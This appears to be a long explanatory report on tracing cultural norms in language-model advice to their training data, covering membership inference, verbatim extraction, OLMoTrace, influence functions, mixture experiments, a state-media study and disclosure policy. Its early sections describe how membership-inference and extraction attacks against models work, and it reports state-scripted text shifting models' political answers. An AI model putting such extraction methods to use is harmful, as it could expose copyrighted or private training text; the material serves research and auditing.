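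A base model's output also offers clues about its training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) generated 5,000 to 10,000 passages from each model, using only a start-of-text marker as the prompt, and had another model sort them by type. The share of web-like passages correlated closely (0.916) with the true share of web text in the training data, but finer features such as style tracked less well. The company could sort its base model's Indonesian passages in the same way to see whether family advice appears at all. This would show which texts the model readily imitates, which is not quite the same as what the developer collected.

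### Testing for particular documents

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, but it also assigns a high probability to ordinary sentences it wasn't trained on. The strongest attacks therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested this approach on models of up to a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In practical settings the attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick the wrong one more than three times in ten.

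Attacks that test whether a text was in a model's training data can do little better than chance without reference models. A counselling company is unlikely to train dozens of reference models to find out whether one Indonesian forum was in the corpus, and the answer would not explain the model's advice.

Extraction aims for stronger proof by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two whole novels almost exactly, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Long matches like these are hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text, but they don't always show where the model got the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a model may have learned a famous passage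 from other sources that quote it, without training on the whole book.

A failed extraction proves much less. The tester may have used the wrong opening words, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite. A test that counts only exact copies can also be too strict. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a zero probability of an exact copy but an 86 per cent probability of a copy with a few small changes. The amount a model memorises also varies greatly between books and between models, so most of its training data may never be extracted.

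A more basic problem with norms is that a model can learn from a million advice columns that adults should put themselves first, without memorising any of the columns. Even if the company fails to extract a single page from an Indonesian family forum, the forum may have been in the corpus and may have influenced the model.

### What the company still does not know

After these tests, the Jakarta company has good reason to think that the model learned the norm in outline, that it often needs a cue to apply it, and that post-training strengthened its lean towards independence. The company does not know whether raters or a written rule caused that change, or where the raters lived. It also does not know whether the missing details were never in the corpus, were removed by a quality filter, or appeared too rarely to matter. Someone with access to the corpus could answer some of these questions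 by searching it.

The company can fix much of the problem without them. Naming Indonesia and adding articles on family care has already changed the advice for 19 of the 28 messages. *PLURAL* (2026) compares remedies that need no access to the original data, including a sentence naming the user's country, the country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, and further training on people's preferences. Whichever it chooses, the company should have its raters judge the new replies to fresh messages. It should also retest the five messages where the raters had defended independence, because advising the son to return to his violent father would be worse than the original fault.

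For the 9 remaining messages, the company may have to fine-tune the model, and the model's training history can then matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* trained models to favour the typical answers of either Democrats or Republicans, then tried to undo that preference. Further training on a balanced set of example answers brought the models back to about equal agreement with both parties. A common form of preference training with the same balance changed them little.

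Models that gave similar answers also differed in how easily an instruction could change those answers. Among models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training, an instruction to pick the Republican answer reversed 14 per cent of answers in those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage, but 39 per cent in those that had started out neutral. The company cannot see its model's training history, but it can run a similar test by checking whether its remedy still works in long conversations and when users argue back.

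The cause matters more for problems the company has not found yet. If the model only lacks details about how Indonesian families share care, the fault may be confined to that subject. But if the developer trained it to put autonomy first, the same preference could affect its advice on marriage, religion and medical decisions, and articles about caring for parents would not correct it. Because the company does not know which is true, it has to test those subjects too.

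## Tracing a norm to its source when the data are open

If the health company in Jakarta had built its assistant on an open-data model, its staff could have searched the training data for Indonesian family advice instead of guessing what the data contained from the assistant's replies. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, publishes the data, code and training decisions behind its OLMo models, and Swiss universities have published the data behind Apertus. Apertus would probably suit the company better because OLMo is mainly an English model, but the best-known tracing work uses OLMo.

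A text search can show that a passage was in the corpus, but researchers have to train models with and without the passage to show that it changed the model's answers. Counting and influence functions give stronger evidence of that effect than a text search does, but weaker evidence than training the models.

### Searching for the words of an answer

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count any phrase in trillions of tokens of training text. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "obey your parents and thank your parents". The two entries that begin with "your parents" are next to each other in the sorted list, so a program can find and count them by repeatedly halving the list. A list of 5 trillion entries needs only about 42 halvings. On a corpus of 1.4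 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The main drawback is the disk space required, which is 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens.

Searching an open training corpus can settle some questions that tests on closed models cannot. The Jakarta company could look up sentences from an Indonesian family forum to see whether the forum was in the corpus. It could also count how often *berbakti* occurs and read the passages around it.

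Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that starts from a model's answer instead. The user gives it a response from an OLMo model, and it returns the response with some passages highlighted, along with training documents that contain them. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the response that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
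2. Keep the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by their length and the rarity of their words. The limit is one passage for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response.

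For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training in about 4.5 seconds. The documents it returns are often only loosely relevant. A judge model gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

A match does not prove that a document caused the answer. Suppose the assistant writes "set healthy boundaries with your family" and the tool finds those words on an American self-help page. The model could have learned the same advice from thousands of pages that word it differently, or from raters who preferred such answers, and might have written the same sentence even if that page had not been in the corpus. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause, or as evidence that the answer is right.

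The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because changing a few words is enough to break one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code, which is harder to reword than advice, with some of the variables renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

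Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, applied OLMoTrace to more than 26,000 English answers to moral dilemmas. Only about 3 per cent of the text overlapped word for word with the training passages the tool found. That probably understates the overlap, because the tool discards passages made of common words. Answers that agreed with human judgments overlapped about as much as those that did not, so there is little sign that the model matched human judgments by copying.

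Post-training documents made up 2.8 per cent of the matches but only about 0.05 per cent of OLMo 2's training documents. They may have had an outsized influence, or they may simply be written in the same style as the answers, as Farid and colleagues suggest.

They also traced about 7,000 answers in five other languages. Most of the matching documents with a known web address were in the same language as the answer, including 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish. A search for exact words can't connect a Spanish answer to an English page from which the model may have learned the idea, so these figures don't show that the model's moral views came from Chinese or Spanish sources.

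### Memorised, borrowed and generic answers

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used corpus counts to sort many answers by their likely origin. They gave OLMo-7B, an early model in the family, openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and let it finish the sentence. They did the same for clothing, collecting 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. Another model picked out 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different kinds of clothing from the completions.

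The researchers then searched the corpus for documents that could have taught the model to link an item to a culture. For each document, they divided the number of mentions of that culture by the number of mentions of all other cultures. When this ratio was at least 1, the document counted if the item and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B can take in at once. When the ratio was between 0.5 and 1, the item and the culture had to appear within two sentences of each other.

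Next came a contribution score:

contribution score = documents that link the item to the culture / all documents that mention the item

If 10,000 documents mentioned miso soup and 3,000 of them linked it to Japan, Japan's score would be 0.3. The researchers calculated this score for each culture for which the model had named the item. They called the item memorised for a culture if its score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the model had named an item for five or fewer cultures, they chose the culture with the highest score, provided that score was above 1/110.

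The remaining answers fell into three groups. Generic items, such as chicken or jeans, came up for at least half of all cultures. Borrowed items were memorised for one culture but named for another. Generalised items were vaguer versions of other items, such as "long top" for the Indian *salwar*. The table shows how often each type occurred.

| Type of answer | Example | Food answers (%) | Clothing answers (%) |
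|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Chicken; jeans | 79.2 | 91.1 |
| Borrowed | A kimono for a Korean neighbour | 11 | 4 |
| Generalised | "Grilled chicken" for *ayam goreng* | 5 | 3 |
| Memorised | Miso soup for a Japanese neighbour | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The model had learned far more than a count of its answers would show, because it rarely named the items it had memorised. Of the different items it named, 46 per cent of the foods and 26 per cent of the clothes were memorised for some culture. Results also varied widely by country, with memorised dishes making up 42 per cent of the food answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad.

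Frequency in the corpus explains part of this. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing. Almost all the generic clothing words were at least 1,000 times as common in the corpus as the memorised ones. Cultures with fewer documents about food were also given more dishes borrowed from other cultures.

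As a check on the method, 257 people born in eight of the countries judged whether items came from their culture or were typical of it. Their judgments agreed fairly well with the method's on clothing (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on food (0.67). Some disagreements are reasonable. For example, the method classed the business suit as memorised for Japan, where many people wear one but few would call it Japanese.

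The statistical rule probably exaggerates borrowing. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + 2.6²), or about 13 per cent, can be 2.6 or more standard deviations above the average. So even if people in twenty countries eat a dish, and the model names it for all twenty, it can count as memorised for at most two. A dish that the model names for exactly six or seven cultures can never count as memorised. The method assigned biryani to India and the hijab to Iran, so it counted as borrowing when the model gave biryani to a Pakistani neighbour or a hijab to a Saudi one, although both are common in those countries.

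The counts also only compare what the corpus contained with what the model wrote. Li and colleagues did not remove the documents about miso soup to see whether the answer changed. Their method would be hard to apply to norms, because a program can search for a dish by name, but people can express a daughter's duty to her sick father in many ways, often without the word "duty".

### Estimating the influence of a document

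An influence function estimates how much a training document affected an answer, even if the two have no words in common. Liu and colleagues trace its use for this purpose to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The standard formula is

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the answer to be explained. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's weights increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of how those rates change as the weights change, averaged over the training data, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number.

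We can derive the formula by supposing that document z counts slightly more in training, by an amount ε. The best weights would then shift by −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). This shift lowers the loss on z, and is larger in directions where the loss on the rest of the data is nearly flat. Multiplying the shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on the answer, and dividing that by ε gives the formula.

If a model has a single parameter, the gradients and H are ordinary numbers. If ∇L(z) is 2, ∇L(q) is 3 and H is 4, the influence is −(3 × 2)/4 = −1.5. The negative sign means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. If the corpus has a billion documents of equal weight, removing this one would raise the loss on the answer by about 1.5 billionths.

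For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document. Liu and colleagues consider the classical method intractable for trillions of tokens. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, but covered only 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. The formula is also accurate only for small changes near the final weights, so it can miss a document that changed the course of training early on.

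In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo 3 7B. They found the scores for single documents too noisy to use, so they added them up by category. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, spread over 576 combinations of topic and format, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Even this sample, less than half a per cent of the corpus, required about 37,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time, or more than four years on a single processor, according to the project's website, *Capabilibara* (2026).

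Literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life had an unusually strong influence on the model's results on a test of everyday social situations. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the literature documents with the highest influence scores. Its test results fell further than when it unlearned random literature documents, so the scores had identified text that affected its performance. This kind of check also worked on two other open models, but the most influential categories differed between models.

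This is the closest any of these methods has come to tracing a norm without relying on its wording, but the documents are categorized by topic and format, not country. To find out whether a preference for independence came from American advice columns, researchers would also need to know each document's region, which is hard to determine for most web pages.

A search for the documents behind a norm may also fail because no particular documents are responsible. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of OLMo 3 on a small sample of its example answers. Filtering out suspect examples worked when a behaviour had a narrow, known source, but many broader behaviours reappeared even when the model had trained only on examples about coding or reasoning. The researchers'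 best guess is that such training brings out a general assistant-like manner that the model had already learned. If favouring independence is part of that manner, deleting examples of family advice might not remove it.

### Training on different mixtures

Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by changing the training data themselves and comparing the resulting models. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) did this for stereotypes in Indonesia. They trained six copies of a small language model, IndoBERT, from scratch, each on a different mixture of text. Three mixtures contained only Indonesian text, from the web, Wikipedia or the news site Liputan6. The other three also included Javanese and Sundanese, two major local languages.

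To test the models, the researchers wrote 544 pairs of sentences and had them translated into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar. The two sentences in a pair differ only in a word or phrase, for example describing Sundanese people as friendly or as stiff. Like Yahia and colleagues, they scored each model by the percentage of pairs in which it favoured the stereotype.

Web text produced the highest score of the three Indonesian sources, 58.5, compared with 55.5 for Wikipedia and 54.6 for news. The researchers think this is probably because nobody had edited the web text. But the gap between web text and Wikipedia, about 16 pairs out of 544, could partly be due to chance, since they report only one run for each mixture. Smaller collections were also repeated more often, because every model trained for the same number of steps.

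Adding local languages generally increased the bias. When Javanese and Sundanese each replaced a tenth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text, the bias score rose in every language tested. The web mixtures showed a similar pattern, except that the one with the most local-language text ended with a lower score in Indonesian. Existing models that other developers had adapted to the region also tended to show more bias. Sailor2 scored 6.1 points higher on average than its base model, Qwen2.5.

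A model that can't read Javanese will choose almost at random and score close to 50. Once it learns the language, it can distinguish familiar descriptions from surprising ones, and its score will tend to rise. This could explain the increase in Javanese and Sundanese, though not the one in Indonesian, so these results do not necessarily mean that Javanese writing is more prejudiced than Indonesian writing. In either case, developers who add local text to correct a foreign default should expect the model to pick up local stereotypes as well.

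These runs give more direct evidence of the mixtures' effects than any search could, but only for a very small model. Each copy processed about 16 billion tokens, compared with 4.6 trillion in OLMo 2's training data. None of the copies went through post-training or was used to give advice.

### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, is the most thorough attempt to connect a source of text to the answers of deployed models. In it, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five of them about China. They first collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Then they searched CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, for web pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

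The researchers found 3.1 million pages that matched state media, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Using the same method, they found only a twelfth as many pages that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the pages that matched state media came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would leave most of this material in the corpus. Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school where one of the researchers works, describes how the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

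To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all three in English in the same way. A judge model compared their answers about Chinese politics with those of a version that had only been fine-tuned.

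After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

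This experiment establishes causation, but its conditions probably enlarge the effect. The scripted articles were the last pretraining text the model saw, and later text tends to affect a model more. The model had also seen little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, and say they don't know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

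The researchers could not run this experiment on closed models, so they looked for signs that those models had been trained on the same material. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state phrases were also less predictable, so the models' training data probably included them.

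The researchers then asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language each had come from, and had nine assistants choose the one more favourable to China. The assistants chose GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese question 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent, close to chance, on questions that weren't about China. The same lean appeared in three other models when a judge model compared the answers, and it also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

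The last study covered 37 countries, including Indonesia, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. The researchers asked four commercial models a total of nearly 5,000 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in the official languages and in English. Where the press was less free, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. Answers about the United States and China in the same languages did not show this pattern, so the languages are unlikely to be the cause. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audits on newer models with similar results.

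### From open models to deployed ones

Findings from small open models are more likely to hold for large closed ones when they concern how models learn rather than how much. For example, text that repeats a view in similar words can shift a model towards that view, and nothing suggests that large models are immune. In the Chinese audit, the larger models had the bigger gaps. The judge model preferred the Chinese answer in 88 per cent of cases for Claude Opus, against 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet, and in 84 per cent for GPT-4o, against 73 per cent for GPT-3.5.

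The size of an effect depends on how much other text the model was trained on and how the developer filtered it. Outsiders cannot know either for a closed model. Matlin and colleagues found that the influential categories varied even among open models. A developer's later training can also outweigh the effect of web text. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99 per cent of the prompts. Both companies can collect the same Chinese web pages, so much of the difference probably comes from what else DeepSeek did.

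The evidence that undisclosed state text changed the commercial models' answers is strong but indirect. The text is common in a public corpus, the models can complete its phrases, adding it to another model's training data has the expected effect, and the same pattern appears in many countries. Each of these facts could have another explanation. Chinese writing produced without state involvement may also be more favorable to China than English writing is, and a model may adjust its answers to the audience suggested by the language of the prompt. These explanations fit the results as a whole less well than state influence does. But nobody outside the companies has compared a deployed model with a copy trained without the state text, so the size of the text's effect on any commercial model is unknown.

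The study is about attitudes to governments, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to family life. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. They found signs of a similar effect with official vaccine schedules. A health ministry or a large religious organisation could meet these conditions, but ordinary Indonesians writing about their parents do not, because no one coordinates what they write. Any influence they have on a model would be spread over many pages with few phrases in common.

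## What fuller disclosure would change, and what it would not

Few developers are likely to publish a whole training corpus as Ai2 does, but the others could still disclose far more than they do now. Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure. One describes the dataset (its size, sources and filtering) and another describes its supply chain (who collected, licensed and labelled the data). The other three give access to the data through membership queries (which check for a particular document), samples, or the full corpus.

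Shen and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy, copyright and data quality. The table applies their levels to a mismatch such as the Indonesian family advice.

| Level | What it could show about the mismatch | Who could use it | Main costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Whether any named source is Indonesian, and which filters the developer ran | Deployers, journalists | Little work, but some legal risk |
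| Supply-chain description | Where the raters lived | Deployers, regulators, labour groups | Getting records from suppliers |
| Membership queries | Whether a known forum or article was in the corpus | Website owners, researchers | A search service, and lawsuits from publishers who find their work |
| Sample access | Roughly how much text comes from Indonesia | Auditors, researchers | Removing personal data, and revealing part of the mixture |
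| Full access | Whether the corpus contained the norm, and how often | Researchers with a lot of computing power, and competitors | Loss of trade secrets, and the greatest legal risk |

A description of training data can more easily support the claim that a country's norms were missing from the data than rule it out. If a developer lists all its sources and none is Indonesian, the model probably had little chance to learn Indonesian family norms. If the list includes an Indonesian newspaper archive, those norms could still be missing, because newspapers print little family advice and a filter may have removed what they did print.

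Membership queries settle narrower questions. Finding an Indonesian family forum in the corpus would rule out its absence as an explanation for the mismatch. If the forum is missing, the model may still have learned the same norm from other forums. A search for exact words would also miss a translated or reworded copy. The search service would cost a large developer little, even with the disk space that an index like Infini-gram's takes up.

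Even full access to the training data would not show whether the company's own system prompt or translation program had caused the problem, or whether Indonesians would consider the advice wrong at all. The company would still have to investigate these questions itself.

### What a random sample could show

Shen and colleagues use "specification gap" to mean the difference between what a disclosure is supposed to achieve and what the rules require developers to disclose. Their example closest to cultural norms is representativeness. They conclude that an auditor needs either all the data or a sufficiently large random sample to judge how well training data represent a group of customers or a society. The public summaries required in the EU and California provide neither. In response to industry objections, California lawmakers changed the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a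 high-level summary".

The sample would not have to be very large. If a region's true share of the documents is p and the auditor draws n documents at random, the estimate will be within this distance of the truth in about 95 of 100 samples:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a region's share is 1 per cent and the auditor samples 10,000 documents, the standard error is about 0.001, so the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. The auditor would usually estimate the share at between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so a sample of 10,000 is as informative about ten billion documents as about one billion.

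Auditors need larger samples to estimate smaller shares with the same relative precision. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets in which data from South America made up less than 0.2 per cent on average. If the true share were 0.2 per cent, a sample of 10,000 documents would give estimates from about 0.11 to 0.29 per cent. To get within a tenth of the true figure, an auditor would need about 190,000 documents.

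A general sample also contains very little text about any one norm. If a region supplies 1 per cent of the corpus and one in a thousand of that region's documents gives family advice, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 documents from the region, and most likely none of them would give family advice. A better method would be to search the whole corpus for family advice and draw the 10,000 documents from the results, provided the search works equally well in every language.

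### What spoils the estimate

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which documents are sampled, and other errors can be much larger. One source of error is that nobody can tell where many documents come from, including about three quarters of those that Al Ghussin and colleagues studied. Suppose an auditor can trace 2,560 of 10,000 documents to a country, and 100 of those are Indonesian. Indonesia's share is 1 per cent if none of the untraced documents is Indonesian, but 3.9 per cent if Indonesian documents are as common among the untraced documents as among the traced ones.

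Looking for place names in the text is only a partial solution. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that programs that do this are precise but miss many places, and work best on formal writing. It also cites evidence that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives, so even a correct location can mislead readers about whose norms a document expresses.

Labelling errors matter most for small regions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, built a program that distinguishes American from British English and correctly labelled 93 per cent of 1,500 news passages. That is accurate enough to compare two large groups. But if an equally accurate program looks for documents from a region that supplies 100 of 10,000, it will find 93 of them and wrongly add 693 of the other 9,900, for an apparent share of 7.9 per cent. An auditor can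 correct for this by estimating how often the program makes each kind of error. However, if the program wrongly adds 7 per cent of the other documents and the auditor believes it adds 6 per cent, the corrected share will be about 2.1 per cent, roughly twice the true share of 1 per cent.

A third problem is that developers do not use all documents equally. If 1 per cent of the files come from a region and the developer trains on them three times but on everything else once, the region's share of training is 2.9 per cent. Long documents also count for more than short ones. The auditor should therefore sample text in the proportions used in training, not from the developer's stored files.

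Post-training data need a separate sample. They make up about 0.05 per cent of OLMo 2's training documents, so a general sample of 10,000 would contain about five. Nayeem and Rafiei show what a breakdown by stage might look like. They searched six public pretraining corpora and 21 public post-training datasets for spellings and words that differ between American and British English. American forms were more common in every one. In the post-training data, American forms accounted for 76 per cent of matches overall, 84 per cent in example chats and 87 per cent in one group of safety preferences. The researchers calculated the pretraining shares differently, so the figures do not show whether American forms become more common between stages. Spelling is also only a rough clue to norms, since a company in Germany may write in American English.

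### Contents and reasons

An accurate figure for Indonesia's share would not explain why it was so small. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains is not enough to hold a developer to account, because the reasons for selecting the data determine whose interests it protects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Orr also objects that dataset documentation makes improvised work look planned in hindsight, which hides where the developer could have chosen differently.

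Research on how people make datasets suggests that some of their choices may have no considered reason behind them. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), at Google, observed that developers often reuse datasets with little insight into the deliberation behind them. Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* and found that they relied on shortcuts, had limited resources and were ambivalent about who was accountable for the result.

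Orr has a good point for anyone trying to correct a mismatch. Suppose two developers each have a corpus with 0.5 per cent Indonesian text. The first developer's crawler rarely reached Indonesian sites. The second collected plenty of Indonesian pages, but a filter tuned for English removed most of them. The two corpora might look the same, but the first developer has to collect more text and the second has to change its filter.

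A deployer, though, has to decide whether to use the model as it is, and the developer's reasons matter less to that decision than what the model learned. A developer can have sensible reasons for every choice and still produce a model that gives unsuitable advice. Stated reasons are also hard to check. Records made at the time, such as the results of an experiment that led a developer to drop a source, would be better evidence than an explanation written for a disclosure form.

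### Would better data mean better advice?

Shen and colleagues point out that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. A developer can compensate for a skewed corpus by giving more weight to the views it lacks, and a model trained on a balanced corpus can still give everyone the same answer. A region's share of the training data therefore does not measure the model's fairness, but it helps show whether a deployer should supply missing knowledge or get the model to apply what it already has.

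Deployers might also learn more from testing the model than from reading about its data. The Jakarta company, in the invented case, corrected the advice for 19 of 28 messages without seeing any training documents. Tests measure what users will receive, including the effects of the deployer's own instructions. A company that can do only one should test. But it can test only the subjects it thinks of, and disclosure can suggest others. If a developer reported that everyone who rated its safety data lived in one country, a deployer elsewhere would have reason to check first how the model handles sex, religion and violence at home.

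### Who would check, and who would read it?

A law can require the right information and still fail because nobody makes companies comply or checks what they publish. Shen and colleagues call this the "enforcement gap", using American food labels as an example. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random products and found that the labels on 48 per cent of them misstated the vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department, which share responsibility for labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

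Training data are harder to check than vitamins because an inspector cannot measure them in the finished product. Even courts have difficulty finding out what was used. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September 2026 hearing in a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used no others.

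California's law on training data names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU has more effective tools. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, which are often the first to notice a mismatch.

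Accurate disclosures may still change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". For a disclosure to have an effect, readers have to understand it and have a better product to switch to, and developers have to respond by improving their data. American home loans come with about 50 disclosure forms, so many that borrowers struggle to see the risks. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly claim to use sources from every country without saying how little it took from most of them.

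The usual reply is that the public does not have to read the summaries, and Shen and colleagues want journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret them. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that disclosure should begin with who needs the information and for which decision. On this view, a hospital choosing a model might learn more from one table of regional shares than from a list of 200,000 web domains. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure.

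The lack of alternatives is harder to overcome. If most developers train on much the same web pages, a deployer may learn that a model was trained on little Indonesian text and find that competing models were trained on no more. Some models do have well-documented data. The AI Accountability Lab gave its top grade for usefulness to the summaries from the French developers Pleias and OpenLLM France and to the one for Apertus. Whether such a model is capable enough depends on the task.

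### How much secrecy is reasonable?

In its lawsuit against California, xAI argues that its disclosures would benefit competitors more than consumers. Others object to the burden of disclosure. Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised a California bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. He argued that much of that information does not exist in usable form and that the largest companies would find it easiest to cope with the law.

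These objections are serious when applied to a list of every work, but much weaker when applied to regional shares, which a developer can estimate from a sample. For more sensitive details, LawAI, a research institute on AI law, describes a compromise in which companies report to a regulator and redact trade secrets from what they publish. California's SB 53, a separate law on AI safety, allows such redactions. LawAI concedes that this may defeat some of the purpose of transparency. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* appeals to the public's right to make informed decisions about new technology. That principle supports some disclosure but does not settle how detailed it should be.

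### Four practical designs

Different people need different disclosures. According to the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, a list of sources is most useful for assessing rights, the exact mixture for theoretical evaluation, the filtering method for replication, and the full dataset for open-source development. A deployer in another country has other needs, and four designs could meet some of them.

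The simplest form of fuller disclosure is a table of regional and language shares for each stage of training, with a row for text of unknown origin. Open Future says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets before the EU settled on broad ranges. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* suggests a lower minimum of stating which sources went into which dataset.

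Developers could produce better regional figures if they recorded the origin of each document when they collected it. *MAPLE* (2026) used about 27 million news articles labelled with their web address and country of origin. It trained some models on news from one continent and others on news from four, with and without these labels. A developer with such records could publish each region's share of the data and test whether the labels improve its model's answers to local questions.

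A second design would disclose where raters live and what instructions they receive. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* describes a related proposal for data sheets that record why and how people created a dataset. Raters' locations alone would not be enough, because a rater in Manila who follows rules written in California may reward the answers that Californians prefer. If the instructions were disclosed, the Jakarta company could ask Indonesian raters to apply them to pairs of replies about family duty, a test that is impossible today. If these raters also marked the independence-first replies higher, the instructions would be a more likely cause than the original raters' backgrounds.

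Developers could also name the base model and any teacher models, as the EU already requires in many cases. A deployer could then look up what researchers have found about those models. Abeja's customers in Japan, for instance, would know to test its model for Chinese government positions. But a deployer would learn little about a closed teacher model's training data from its name.

The fourth design gives auditors confidential access to the data and lets them publish only their findings. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator, can provide this access. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system in which the enclave produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. The auditor and the developer release their data only if the fingerprint matches software they have both been able to inspect. The software must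 also prevent administrators from logging in afterwards and changing the program, because that would defeat the check.

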